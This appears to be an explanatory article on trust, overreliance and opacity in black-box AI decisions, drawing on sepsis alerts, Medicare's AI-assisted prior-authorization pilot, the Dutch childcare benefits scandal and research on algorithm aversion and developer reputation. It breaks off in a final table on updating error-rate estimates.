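# Public Trust and Overreliance in Black-Box AI Decisions on Health, Safety and Privacy

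## What black-box decisions, trust and overreliance mean

An AI system is a black box when the people relying on it cannot follow how it gets from input to output, because it is secret, too technical or too complex. Hospitals, police forces, armies, carmakers and online services use such systems in high-stakes decisions, where an error can cause someone to lose their health, life, liberty or control of personal information. Researchers have two worries that seem to conflict. One is that people will refuse to trust systems they cannot inspect, and so lose the benefit of good ones. The other is that people will follow the systems without checking and act on their mistakes. Both worries arise with hospital alerts that warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

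At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, software called Sepsis Watch rated emergency patients by their risk of sepsis. Nurses who saw a high rating had instructions to call an emergency doctor at once. The WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors asked why the algorithm had flagged a patient, and the nurses could not tell them. The developers had built no explanation function, because with many machine-learning models nobody can pinpoint why the model made a particular decision. So nurses began reading the patient's chart after an alert to prepare to defend it. The doctor then heard the nurse's own case for sepsis, which may have had nothing to do with the algorithm's calculation. Reading a chart to defend an alert is also somewhat different from reading it to check whether the alert is right.

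### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the complexity of the model.

A system can be a black box because the company or government that owns it deliberately withholds the code, the training data or the test results, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people gaming the system. A doctor then cannot find out what kinds of patients the developer used to build the model, and a patient cannot learn which facts about her went into the score. A regulator sees only what the owner hands over, unless the law requires more.

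Even if the company published the full program, most people would not understand it, because reading code is a specialist skill. A doctor could not tell from it whether the developers had chosen a sensible definition of sepsis for the model to learn. A patient would probably understand even less, and a regulator would have to hire specialists to check it.

Some models are too complex for even specialists to interpret. Training adjusts a machine-learning model's many numerical weights until its outputs fit past cases, and those weights need not correspond to anything a person would call a reason. Burrell's example was a neural network that recognises handwritten digits without breaking the task into parts that make sense to people, such as a horizontal bar or a closed loop. With a sepsis score, the doctor cannot check whether a patient's number rests on her falling blood pressure or on a quirk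 of record-keeping. The patient has no stated reason to contest, and the regulator cannot confirm just by reading the model that similar patients get similar scores.

Disclosure laws can help with secrecy, and training or hired experts can help with a lack of technical knowledge, but neither does much about complexity. Even so, a hospital that can't tell how a model works can often check how well it works by comparing its alerts with what later happened to patients. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) recounts that evaluators did this for a sepsis model from Epic, a health records company, after hospitals across the United States had adopted it. They found the model substantially less accurate than its marketing had promised. Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model, and that a second version performs better.

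### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

A nurse who cannot inspect an AI system's calculation must decide on other grounds whether to depend on it. Her willingness to depend on it is usually called trust, though researchers use the word loosely. *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) cites a review in which 75% of articles on "appropriate trust" in AI never defined the idea.

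One of the two standard definitions of trust comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Trust in this sense requires risk. In this model, trust depends on how readily a person trusts others in general and on how they see three qualities in the other party. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so an employee might trust a colleague with the accounts but not with an important client. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person trusting, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable.

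The model only partly fits software. A sepsis alert can be good or bad at detecting sepsis, but it has no goodwill or principles. Only the company that built it and the hospital that bought it could have those. Some philosophers conclude that the word trust does not apply to AI. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Commission's expert group on AI, dismissed the phrase "trustworthy AI" as conceptual nonsense. Other philosophers have adapted theories of trust to cover machines.

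The other standard definition, from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), avoids much of this trouble because it was written with machines in mind. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See replaced the three personal qualities with three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it (corresponding to ability). Process is how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation (integrity). Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended (benevolence). A black box hides most of the information about process, so trust in it has to rest on its record and on beliefs about its makers. Lee and See warn that trust with only a single basis can be volatile.

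Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system, namely how far it deserves to be relied on for a given task. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. Calibrated trust also has to vary with the case. If an alert works well on most patients but badly on those with leukaemia, a nurse whose trust is right on average will still trust it too much on the leukaemia ward. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity. They use "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between more and less capable systems.

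Trust can rest on good reasons and still be poorly calibrated. Baltes and colleagues describe a distinction philosophers draw between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches the facts. A hospital that studies a vendor's performance reports may be justified in trusting the product, but if the vendor forged the reports, that trust is not well-grounded.

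Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not one trusts it. "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", in Lee and See's words, since workload, time pressure and self-confidence also matter. Hospital rules can even require staff to rely on a system they do not trust. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse in Sacramento, received a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account. She still had to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Mayer and colleagues had earlier described how employees cooperate with colleagues they do not trust because a powerful manager is watching or because they have no alternative.

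Survey answers and followed recommendations are evidence of different things. In *Humans, AI, and Context*, which draws on interviews with users of a bird identification app, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) strictly distinguish reliance, measured by how often people follow advice, from attitudes, measured by asking for ratings. They add that if participants have nothing to lose, their ratings show only confidence, since trust requires vulnerability.

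Peters and Scharlau measured both trust and reliance in the same experiments. Participants sorted images first alone and then with advice from a pretend AI, and the researchers promised the three best performers a bonus. Participants rated their trust and distrust on separate seven-point scales, because a person can have a good deal of both, for instance when using a system while double-checking it. The researchers measured reliance by how often a person's answer matched the advice and how often the person dropped an earlier answer to agree with it. Midway through, they made the advice much worse. After the bad stretch, trust ratings had risen and distrust ratings had fallen, although the researchers had expected trust to fall. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the advice was improving.

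### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

Reliance is good or bad depending on the advice, which gives four combinations. The table uses a sepsis alert as the example.

| | The user follows the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: a patient with sepsis gets early treatment | Underreliance, or disuse: a patient with sepsis waits |
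| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance, or misuse, if a reasonable check would have shown the error | Appropriate rejection: a patient avoids treatment she does not need |

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean its neglect or underuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

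According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and an alert catches 16 of them but also fires for a tenth of the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, about one in seven, are right. Most alerts a nurse dismisses will be false, but dismissing them all means missing 16 patients with sepsis. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the nonprofit Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that staff were turning off alerts from some older warning programs without acknowledging them. The AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* reports that, with a newer system called TREWS, patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when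 staff dismissed it, confirmed it later or never addressed it. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, though harder cases may still explain some of the gap.

Wrong advice is harder to identify, as an incident in a Nevada emergency department shows. Scientific American reports that the nurse Adam Hart was listening to an ambulance report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis flag appeared. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were not working properly, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse cited the alert and told him to do it anyway. He refused, and a doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The flag may have been correct.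 If Hart was right, the mistake was the protocol's order to give fluids, and following that order would have been overreliance because the catheter was plainly visible.

The charge nurse's insistence looks like automation bias, the tendency to give automated advice more weight than the other evidence warrants, although an outsider could hardly tell it from simply following a protocol. In automation complacency, by contrast, people monitor a system less because they assume it works, which researchers have linked to how people divide their attention. People make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, such as sepsis in a patient who triggered no alert.

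Many researchers define overreliance more simply than the table does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines it as any case in which a user accepts incorrect advice. This makes overreliance easy to count, but it also makes users responsible for errors that nobody in their place could have caught. The table's condition about a reasonable check matters most when the system is better at the task than the user.

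Suppose a nurse working alone would judge 80 of 100 patients correctly, and an alert system would judge 90 correctly. If she always follows the system, ten more patients get the right decision than if she worked alone. Following it into its ten errors is not in itself overreliance. But if checking the chart would have exposed four of those errors, following the system in those four cases is overreliance. Checking helps only if she can tell the system's errors from its correct judgments. If she corrects those four errors and changes nothing else, 94 patients get the right decision, but if she also overrules eight correct judgments, only 86 do, fewer than the 90 she would get right without checking.

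Raees and Papangelis argue that following everything an accurate system recommends is not "appropriate" reliance, because the user is merely complying. They have a point, since that user will keep complying when the system meets a kind of patient it handles badly. To see whether people can tell good advice from bad, some researchers look only at cases where the person and the system disagree at first. They count how often people drop a wrong answer for correct advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice. This requires recording each person's answer before they see the advice, which 20 of the 22 experiments in the review did. Twenty of the 22 also used lay participants, mostly on tasks unlike hospital work. In Hart's emergency department, the flag appeared before he had examined the patient, so there was no earlier judgement to compare.

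The nurse in the calculation above knows that the system is right 90 times in 100, but with a black box she often would not know how accurate it is. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex for its users to understand fully, so opacity makes trust matter more while removing much of the information people need to calibrate it. A patient who learns that a hidden calculation helped decide her treatment, and who knows nothing of its makers or its record, may well not trust it. A nurse on the same ward has seen the alert work, knows that her hospital chose it and has a protocol telling her to act on it, so she may follow it further than its accuracy justifies. Opacity can therefore lower public trust in a system while leaving its users relying on it too much.

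## How opacity and exposed failures lower public confidence

### What the surveys show

Whether public trust in AI is falling depends on what pollsters ask. In the United States, Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly slipped in 2026 after two years of gains, though it remains above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Confidence in AI to act in the public interest hardly changed between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from the research organisation NORC contains only one measurement of Americans' trust in the information AI provides, so it cannot show a trend.

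Two other sources extend beyond the US. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) covers confidence in government use of AI across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports an Ipsos poll in which optimism and nervousness about AI both rose.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
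| Gallup | US adults, 2026 | Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly? | 27% "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 |
| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, July 2026 | Are you confident that AI will act in the public interest? | 46%, about the same as in late 2024 |
| NORC | 1,090 US adults, November 2025 | How much do you trust the information provided by AI? | 5% a lot, 45% some, 31% not much, 19% not at all |
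| OECD | Adults in OECD countries, 2025 | How confident are you that government agencies using AI will achieve each of six good outcomes? | 35% confident of none, 22% of five or six |
| Stanford HAI | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, March–April 2025 | Do AI products have more benefits than drawbacks? Do they make you nervous? | 59% see more benefits, up from 55% in 2024; 52% are nervous, up two points |

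Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from their different questions. Someone can find a chatbot's answers mostly reliable and still doubt that an insurer will use the same technology responsibly, which may be why half of NORC's respondents expressed at least some trust but only about a quarter of Gallup's did. The samples also differed. NORC's poll was nationally representative, while Rutgers weighted a nonrandom online sample to match the population.

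Average confidence can also stay steady while groups move in opposite directions. In the Rutgers surveys, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Opacity can hardly explain this, since any change in how hard AI systems are to inspect would have been the same for both parties.

The OECD's 35% probably overstates outright distrust. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10, and the OECD counted only 6 and above as confident. A person who answered 5 to all six questions, or said "don't know" each time, is therefore grouped with someone who is sure that the government will misuse AI. The answers about particular outcomes are better evidence on opacity. While 43% were confident that AI would help tailor services to people's needs and 42% that it would cut costs, only 34% expected agencies to be open about how they use it, 35% expected fair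 treatment and 32% expected protection of their personal information. Many people seem to think that government AI will work but that they won't be able to see how agencies use it.

People may use AI more without trusting it more. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of US adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% to 72% between late 2024 and summer 2026. Confidence stayed flat over that period, while the share who said AI made them angry rose from 19% to 30%. Gallup's measure of trust fell during part of the same period. Some of this use is required, as 31% of employed adults told the Rutgers researchers that they must use AI for their job. Still, people who use AI more tend to trust it more. In NORC's poll, 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had some or a lot of trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never used it. NORC suggests that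 familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and a single poll cannot separate the two effects.

### A hidden decision about treatment

Surveys are better at measuring how many people distrust AI than why they do. A pilot in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, shows distrust forming around one set of decisions. Medicare has traditionally paid for most treatments without requiring advance approval. In January 2026, the pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), began requiring it for 13 services that officials consider prone to fraud or overuse, including epidural injections for back pain. The pilot covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

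Private companies review the requests with the help of AI. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says the companies should approve requests automatically where possible, but a human clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can skip the request, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI decide without supervision who gets priority for a medical procedure. The promise of human review addresses this widespread worry, but patients cannot see how carefully the clinician reviews their case.

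Some doctors say the reasons they receive for refusals make no sense. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026) reports that James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had documented four times that a patient had no numbness, but the reviewing company refused the spinal procedure and cited numbness. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection for a patient and received a refusal about mid-back procedures. Doctors suspect that the AI garbles records or makes things up, but Jeremy Friese, head of the Oklahoma contractor Humata Health, said he had not heard of any such errors. A tired human reviewer could make the same mistakes, and the doctors cannot find out whether a person or a program misread the file.

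Others got no reasons at all. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors during the first three months. In late February, CMS learned that Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no letters telling doctors or patients what it had decided. In March, CMS told Virtix Health, which covers Washington, that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete decision letters.

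CMS lets doctors resubmit a refused request as often as they like, discuss it with a clinician at the company, and appeal if Medicare denies the claim. But doctors can only guess what evidence to add if they are not told why a request was refused, and they cannot appeal until they receive a decision. In early February, 459 cases in New Jersey were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, although the contractor should have decided within three. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for records of the pilot and found a request that had gone unanswered for 83 days (EFF, 2026).

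Patients mostly describe the burden. Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, told KFF Health News that he spent ten hours on the road for one injection because he learned only on his first trip that he needed approval. His clinic then asked him to return to fill out a form about how he felt, and he did not go. Doctors in Ohio wrote on feedback forms that patients cried in pain while they waited.

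Responsibility is also hard to assign. CMS sets the coverage rules, a company applies them, software sorts the requests and a clinician confirms the refusals. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. CMS did supervise the companies and threatened to withhold payments from Innovaccer, the Ohio contractor, for failing to open its online portal on time. But those warnings became public only in late October, after the lawsuit, so they could not reassure patients and doctors for most of the year. In January, Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program’s Lack of Details Worries Critics* (2026) had already reported complaints from lawmakers and Medicare rights groups that the administration was withholding details.

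The companies' pay adds to the suspicion. Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, they earn a share of the savings from requests they refuse. To discourage wrongful refusals, CMS audits decisions, pays only once per patient for a given service, and withholds or takes back the money if an appeal succeeds. EFF objects that poor scores for accuracy and timeliness reduce a company's pay by only 5–10%. The financial interest is public, but outsiders cannot see whether it affects the reviews. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. This could be because companies were protecting their income or because doctors were submitting many requests that did not meet Medicare's rules.

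CMS argues that the pilot protects patients from needless procedures. Abe Sutton, who directs the centre administering it, told KFF Health News that it aims "to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care". The agency has some grounds for concern about overuse, since Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the services under review, had risen nearly 700% in two years. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients in the six states received 15% fewer epidural injections than expected from trends elsewhere, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

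### Is opacity itself the cause?

The Medicare pilot cannot show how much of this distrust comes from opacity. Patients would resent waiting weeks for treatment even with a full explanation. In a January poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 69% of insured adults called prior authorisation a burden. Some of the pilot's problems did not involve AI decisions. According to EFF, Innovaccer told CMS about a month before the launch that it would automatically approve every request until its software was ready.

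In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine visiting a clinic with a rash, where an AI would analyse a photograph of it and make an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose the visit they would prefer from each pair. The researchers randomly varied how good the AI was, whether a clinician was present, what data the developers had trained the AI on, and who had approved it. Because these features varied independently, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that someone would pick a visit, averaged over the others.

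| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
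| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the federal regulator (FDA) | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a leading hospital | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 |

Ratings of trust followed almost the same pattern. Performance at a specialist's level or better mattered more than a clinician's presence, and every approval label mattered less than either. This ranking partly reflects the options offered, since the performance levels ranged widely, from worse than a general practitioner to better than a specialist. In another survey experiment, reported in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, regulatory approval had about the same effect as performance. Telling people that a regulator had approved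 an AI device raised the odds that they would intend to use it by 73%, and telling them that it performed well rather than badly raised the odds by 59%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Bracic and colleagues did not vary whether the AI explained its diagnosis, so their experiment tests opacity only indirectly. In the most relevant result, people preferred an AI trained on representative data to one whose training data they knew nothing about, but they rated the unknown data no better than data from disproportionately white, male and wealthy people. Some may have assumed the worst when they had no information. The researchers also point out that real patients rarely learn about an AI's performance, data or approval. A system that performs very well may therefore gain little trust from it.

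*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies of how much people value explainable AI, with 2,475 participants in the US and UK. An AI counted as explainable if people could understand in non-technical terms how it reached a decision. On average, participants rated this as more than moderately important, and they cared more when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something in short supply, such as vaccines. In one study, the ratings dropped only slightly as the system's accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, which suggests that people want explanations for reasons beyond guarding against inaccurate systems.

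However, participants leaned towards accuracy when they had to trade it off against explainability. They moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. The preference for accuracy was fairly small, at about a quarter of the standard deviation of the answers, which is surprising because an AI with no accuracy would be useless. It was somewhat stronger for high stakes and scarce resources, the same conditions that made people value explanations most when accuracy was not at issue. The researchers concede that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have tipped people towards it.

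How much people value an explanation also depends on the kind of decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two citizens' juries in the UK, each with 18 members of the public who deliberated for five days. The juries put accuracy first in healthcare scenarios, but elsewhere they valued explanations at least as much, partly because an explanation can help people do better next time. The Medicare pilot falls somewhere between the two, because it concerns medical care but determines whether an insurer will pay, and a doctor whose request is denied needs to know what to change.

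Opacity lowers trust, but people in these experiments would often accept an unexplained system if they had good evidence that it worked. With the Medicare pilot, people have neither an explanation nor that evidence, and they are even harder to persuade once they have seen the system fail.

### What a visible failure does

Algorithm aversion is psychologists' term for the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey offered people money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Participants could rely on a statistical model or on human judgement. Those who had first seen the model forecast and make errors were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. Participants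 also lost confidence faster in a model than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

Abandoning the better forecaster cost the participants money, but it is reasonable to lose some trust after an error. How much depends on what else a person knows. Suppose a doctor thinks a new review system is equally likely to be good, with errors in 5% of cases, or poor, with errors in 25%. If the first decision she checks is wrong, the chance that the system is poor rises from 50% to 83%, because a poor system is five times as likely to produce an error. If she has already checked 19 decisions and found them all correct, the chance after the same error is only about 5%. Most people have never checked any output of the black-box systems that make decisions about them. A failure in the news may be their only evidence, so giving it a lot of weight is not irrational.

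Poornima Madhavan, Douglas Wiegmann and Frank Lacson (2006) found that people trusted an automated aid less when it missed things they could easily have spotted themselves than when it failed on hard cases. Users naturally infer from an easy mistake that the system will also fail at harder tasks, but this inference is less reliable for machines than for people, because machines can fail at simple tasks and still do well at complicated ones. Confusing a patient's neck with the middle of the back is an easy mistake of this kind, and it probably harms the Medicare pilot's reputation more than a debatable judgement about who needs surgery. Errors that nobody recognises may not lower trust. In the image-sorting experiments by Peters and Scharlau, trust rose even though the advice had become much worse.

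Distrust can spread from one system to another. *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, found that people who learned of a mistake by a government algorithm expected a different algorithm to fail too. People who learned of an official's mistake were less inclined to expect the same of another official. The paper attributes this difference to people seeing AI systems as much alike and humans as individuals. Expecting a second algorithm to fail is sound reasoning if two agencies bought the same software or trained it on similar data, but weak if the systems have little in common. The OECD reports that public resistance was a potential problem in almost half of the government uses of AI it reviewed, and that earlier failures of algorithms had partly shaped people's concerns.

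### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

One failure the OECD describes is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. The OECD attributes the accusations to an algorithm that disproportionately targeted families with dual nationality or a migrant background, but the algorithm was only one cause. The tax authority used a model to score applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Officials also pursued whole groups of parents by investigating the childcare agencies those parents used. The consequences were so severe because the authority read the law strictly. A missing document or a small unpaid contribution could lead it to reclaim a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros.

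Opacity hid the unfairness and made it hard to fight. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model sent high-scoring applications to officials for review without telling them why the score was high. Officials who saw only that a family was high-risk could not tell that nationality had contributed to the score, and they had a reason to look for something wrong in the application. Parents did not know that a model had scored them. Many could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong, and when some obtained their files, officials had blacked out much of the text. Complexity accounts for only some of this opacity, and much of it was what Burrell calls secrecy. The authority could have disclosed its use of nationality, and the censoring of the files had nothing to do with machine learning.

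The damage reached the institutions behind the model. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents, and the government resigned the following month. Nobody can separate the algorithm's effect on public trust from that of the ruined families and the years of denials. Distrust of an institution can also spread to its systems. In the OECD survey, individuals who trusted their government were more optimistic about its use of AI, and the strongest predictor of optimism was confidence that the government would regulate new technologies properly. But countries with high trust in government were not consistently more optimistic, so such trust does not guarantee that people will accept AI.

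### When distrust is warranted

Dutch parents who stopped trusting the tax authority were right, because it was treating them unfairly and concealing how. Webb also has good reason to rely less on the Medicare pilot's refusals, because he saw one that contradicted his own records. He cannot tell how much less, since he does not know whether such errors affect one refusal in 20 or one in 1,000. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the companies' software for accuracy, bias or invented information. After receiving about 1,000 pages of records, EFF reported that little was still known about the AI systems. Until someone publishes an error rate, doctors have to check the refusals themselves.

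The same caution harms people when the system is better than the alternative. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* cites a survey in which 40% of people signed up for a diagnosis by a healthcare provider and only 26% for one by AI. Most preferred the human even if that meant a higher risk of misdiagnosis. Bracic and colleagues could not have detected such a refusal, because every visit in their experiment involved AI. If an AI misdiagnoses 5 patients in 100 and the available doctor misdiagnoses 10, then for every 100 patients who insist on the doctor, about five more will be misdiagnosed. Some patients may still reasonably want a person who will listen to them and answer for the result.

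## How a developer's reputation takes the place of evidence

A patient choosing between a doctor and an AI would want to know how often each gets the diagnosis wrong, but she will rarely find a figure for either. She can't inspect a black-box system, so she may judge it by the developer's reputation, and the hospital that bought it may have done much the same. The standard economic explanation of why buyers rely on reputation begins with used cars.

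### The market for lemons

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), named after American slang for bad cars, describes what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose the quality of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so they all sell at one price. At a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, and those cars average 0.5. Buyers value such a car at 0.75, so they won't pay 1. If the price drops to 0.75, the best of the remaining cars leave the market, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay only about 0.56. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars are sold.

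Car buyers find out later what they bought, but people who rely on a black-box system often cannot judge its quality even after using it. If an AI rates a mole as harmless and the patient has no biopsy, she may never learn whether the rating was right. Economists call products like this credence goods, and medical treatment was a standard example long before AI.

In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), researchers set up a small market for lemons with simulated AI systems. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions, such as whether a picture showed skin cancer or whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, while the bad ones, the lemons, were right only 15% of the time. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, which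 was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons.

Participants who saw only names used the AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, even though they learned after each decision whether it had been correct. The accuracy scores helped considerably. When six of the ten systems were lemons, choosing among the six high scorers instead of at random raised the chance of getting a good one from 40% to 67%. The improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. It shrank when nine of the ten were lemons, because only one of the four high scorers was good.

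The names in this experiment meant nothing to the participants. In real markets, buyers can use names to judge quality, and Akerlof counted brand names among the institutions that keep bad products from driving out good ones. A buyer who has had one bad product from a company can avoid its next one, and the company knows this. Someone with no accuracy score and no experience of the system can still ask who made it.

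### What a good name is evidence of

People may trust a product because its developer has a reputation for competence or good intentions, because the product is popular, or because a respected institution has endorsed it. These reasons support different conclusions, but they are easy to merge into one general impression that the product is "trusted".

Kim and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, the bird identification app, and heard several reasons for trusting it. Most thought the app was very capable because they had seen it identify birds correctly nine or ten times out of ten. One assumed it was pretty accurate because so many people used it. None of the participants knew how the app worked. They believed in its integrity because the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, a respected centre for bird research, had developed it, and one said this was why they trusted it. They thought the app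 had good intentions largely because they thought well of birders. Two contrasted it with advertising or with voice assistants that might be monitoring people, although Merlin may also collect users' locations.

Some of these inferences are better than others. Cornell's knowledge of birds is a good reason to expect correctly labelled training photographs, but a weaker reason to expect a well-built AI model. Good intentions reveal little about accuracy, since a charity can build a poor diagnostic tool. Popularity is useful evidence if users can spot mistakes and leave, but if most of them chose the product because others had, a million users are hardly better evidence than the first thousand. The value of an endorsement depends on how carefully the endorser checked the product. A hospital that tested a system on its own patients has evidence of how well it works, but one that merely bought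 it may know no more than the patient does. Certification by an independent tester can replace some of this guesswork if the tester examined the right thing.

People can trust a product they don't use. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), 54% of people who knew of ChatGPT but did not use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants. The figure for Google's Gemini was 60%. A product's name can also suggest abilities, as some names for driver-assistance systems do.

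Users still checked Merlin's identifications despite its good reputation. They were more sceptical when the app named a rare bird or one that was hard to tell apart from other species. Some compared their photograph with the reference pictures, or listened to reference recordings until one matched. Others asked more experienced birders, and a few disregarded any identification they could not confirm. Kim and colleagues asked participants whether they would recommend the app to a vet treating a sick bird of unknown species. One doubted that the developers had trained it on sick birds and could "totally see it doing something crazy".

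The 20 participants were active users who enjoyed looking at birds, lost little by a mistake and had pictures to compare, so they were unusually well placed to check the app's answers. Even so, those who knew least about birds could not check them. One said the app had been perfect as far as they knew, but they did not know enough to notice its mistakes. A patient reading an AI's diagnosis is usually more like this participant than like the expert birders.

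### Reputation as a starting estimate

A simple calculation shows how a reputation can outweigh what a user later sees. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in real users. Suppose a doctor expects a system from a famous developer to be wrong in 0.2% of cases, and one from an unknown developer to be wrong in 10%. She holds the first belief more firmly, as if she had seen 500 cases with one error, and the second as if she had seen ten cases with one error. Statisticians write these beliefs as Beta(1, 499) and Beta(1, 9), where the first number counts the imagined errors and the second counts the imagined correct answers.

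To update her estimate, she adds the real cases to the imagined ones. If she checks 100 cases from the famous developer's system and finds two errors, she has three errors in 600 cases, or 0.5%. If she finds two errors in 100 cases from the unknown developer's system, she has three errors in 110 cases, or 2.7%.

| The doctor's estimate of the error rate | Famous developer | Unknown developer |
|---|---|---|
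| Before she uses the system | 0.2% | 10% |
| After she checks 100 cases and finds two errors | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| After 100 cases that she does not check and counts as correct | 0.17% | 0.9% |

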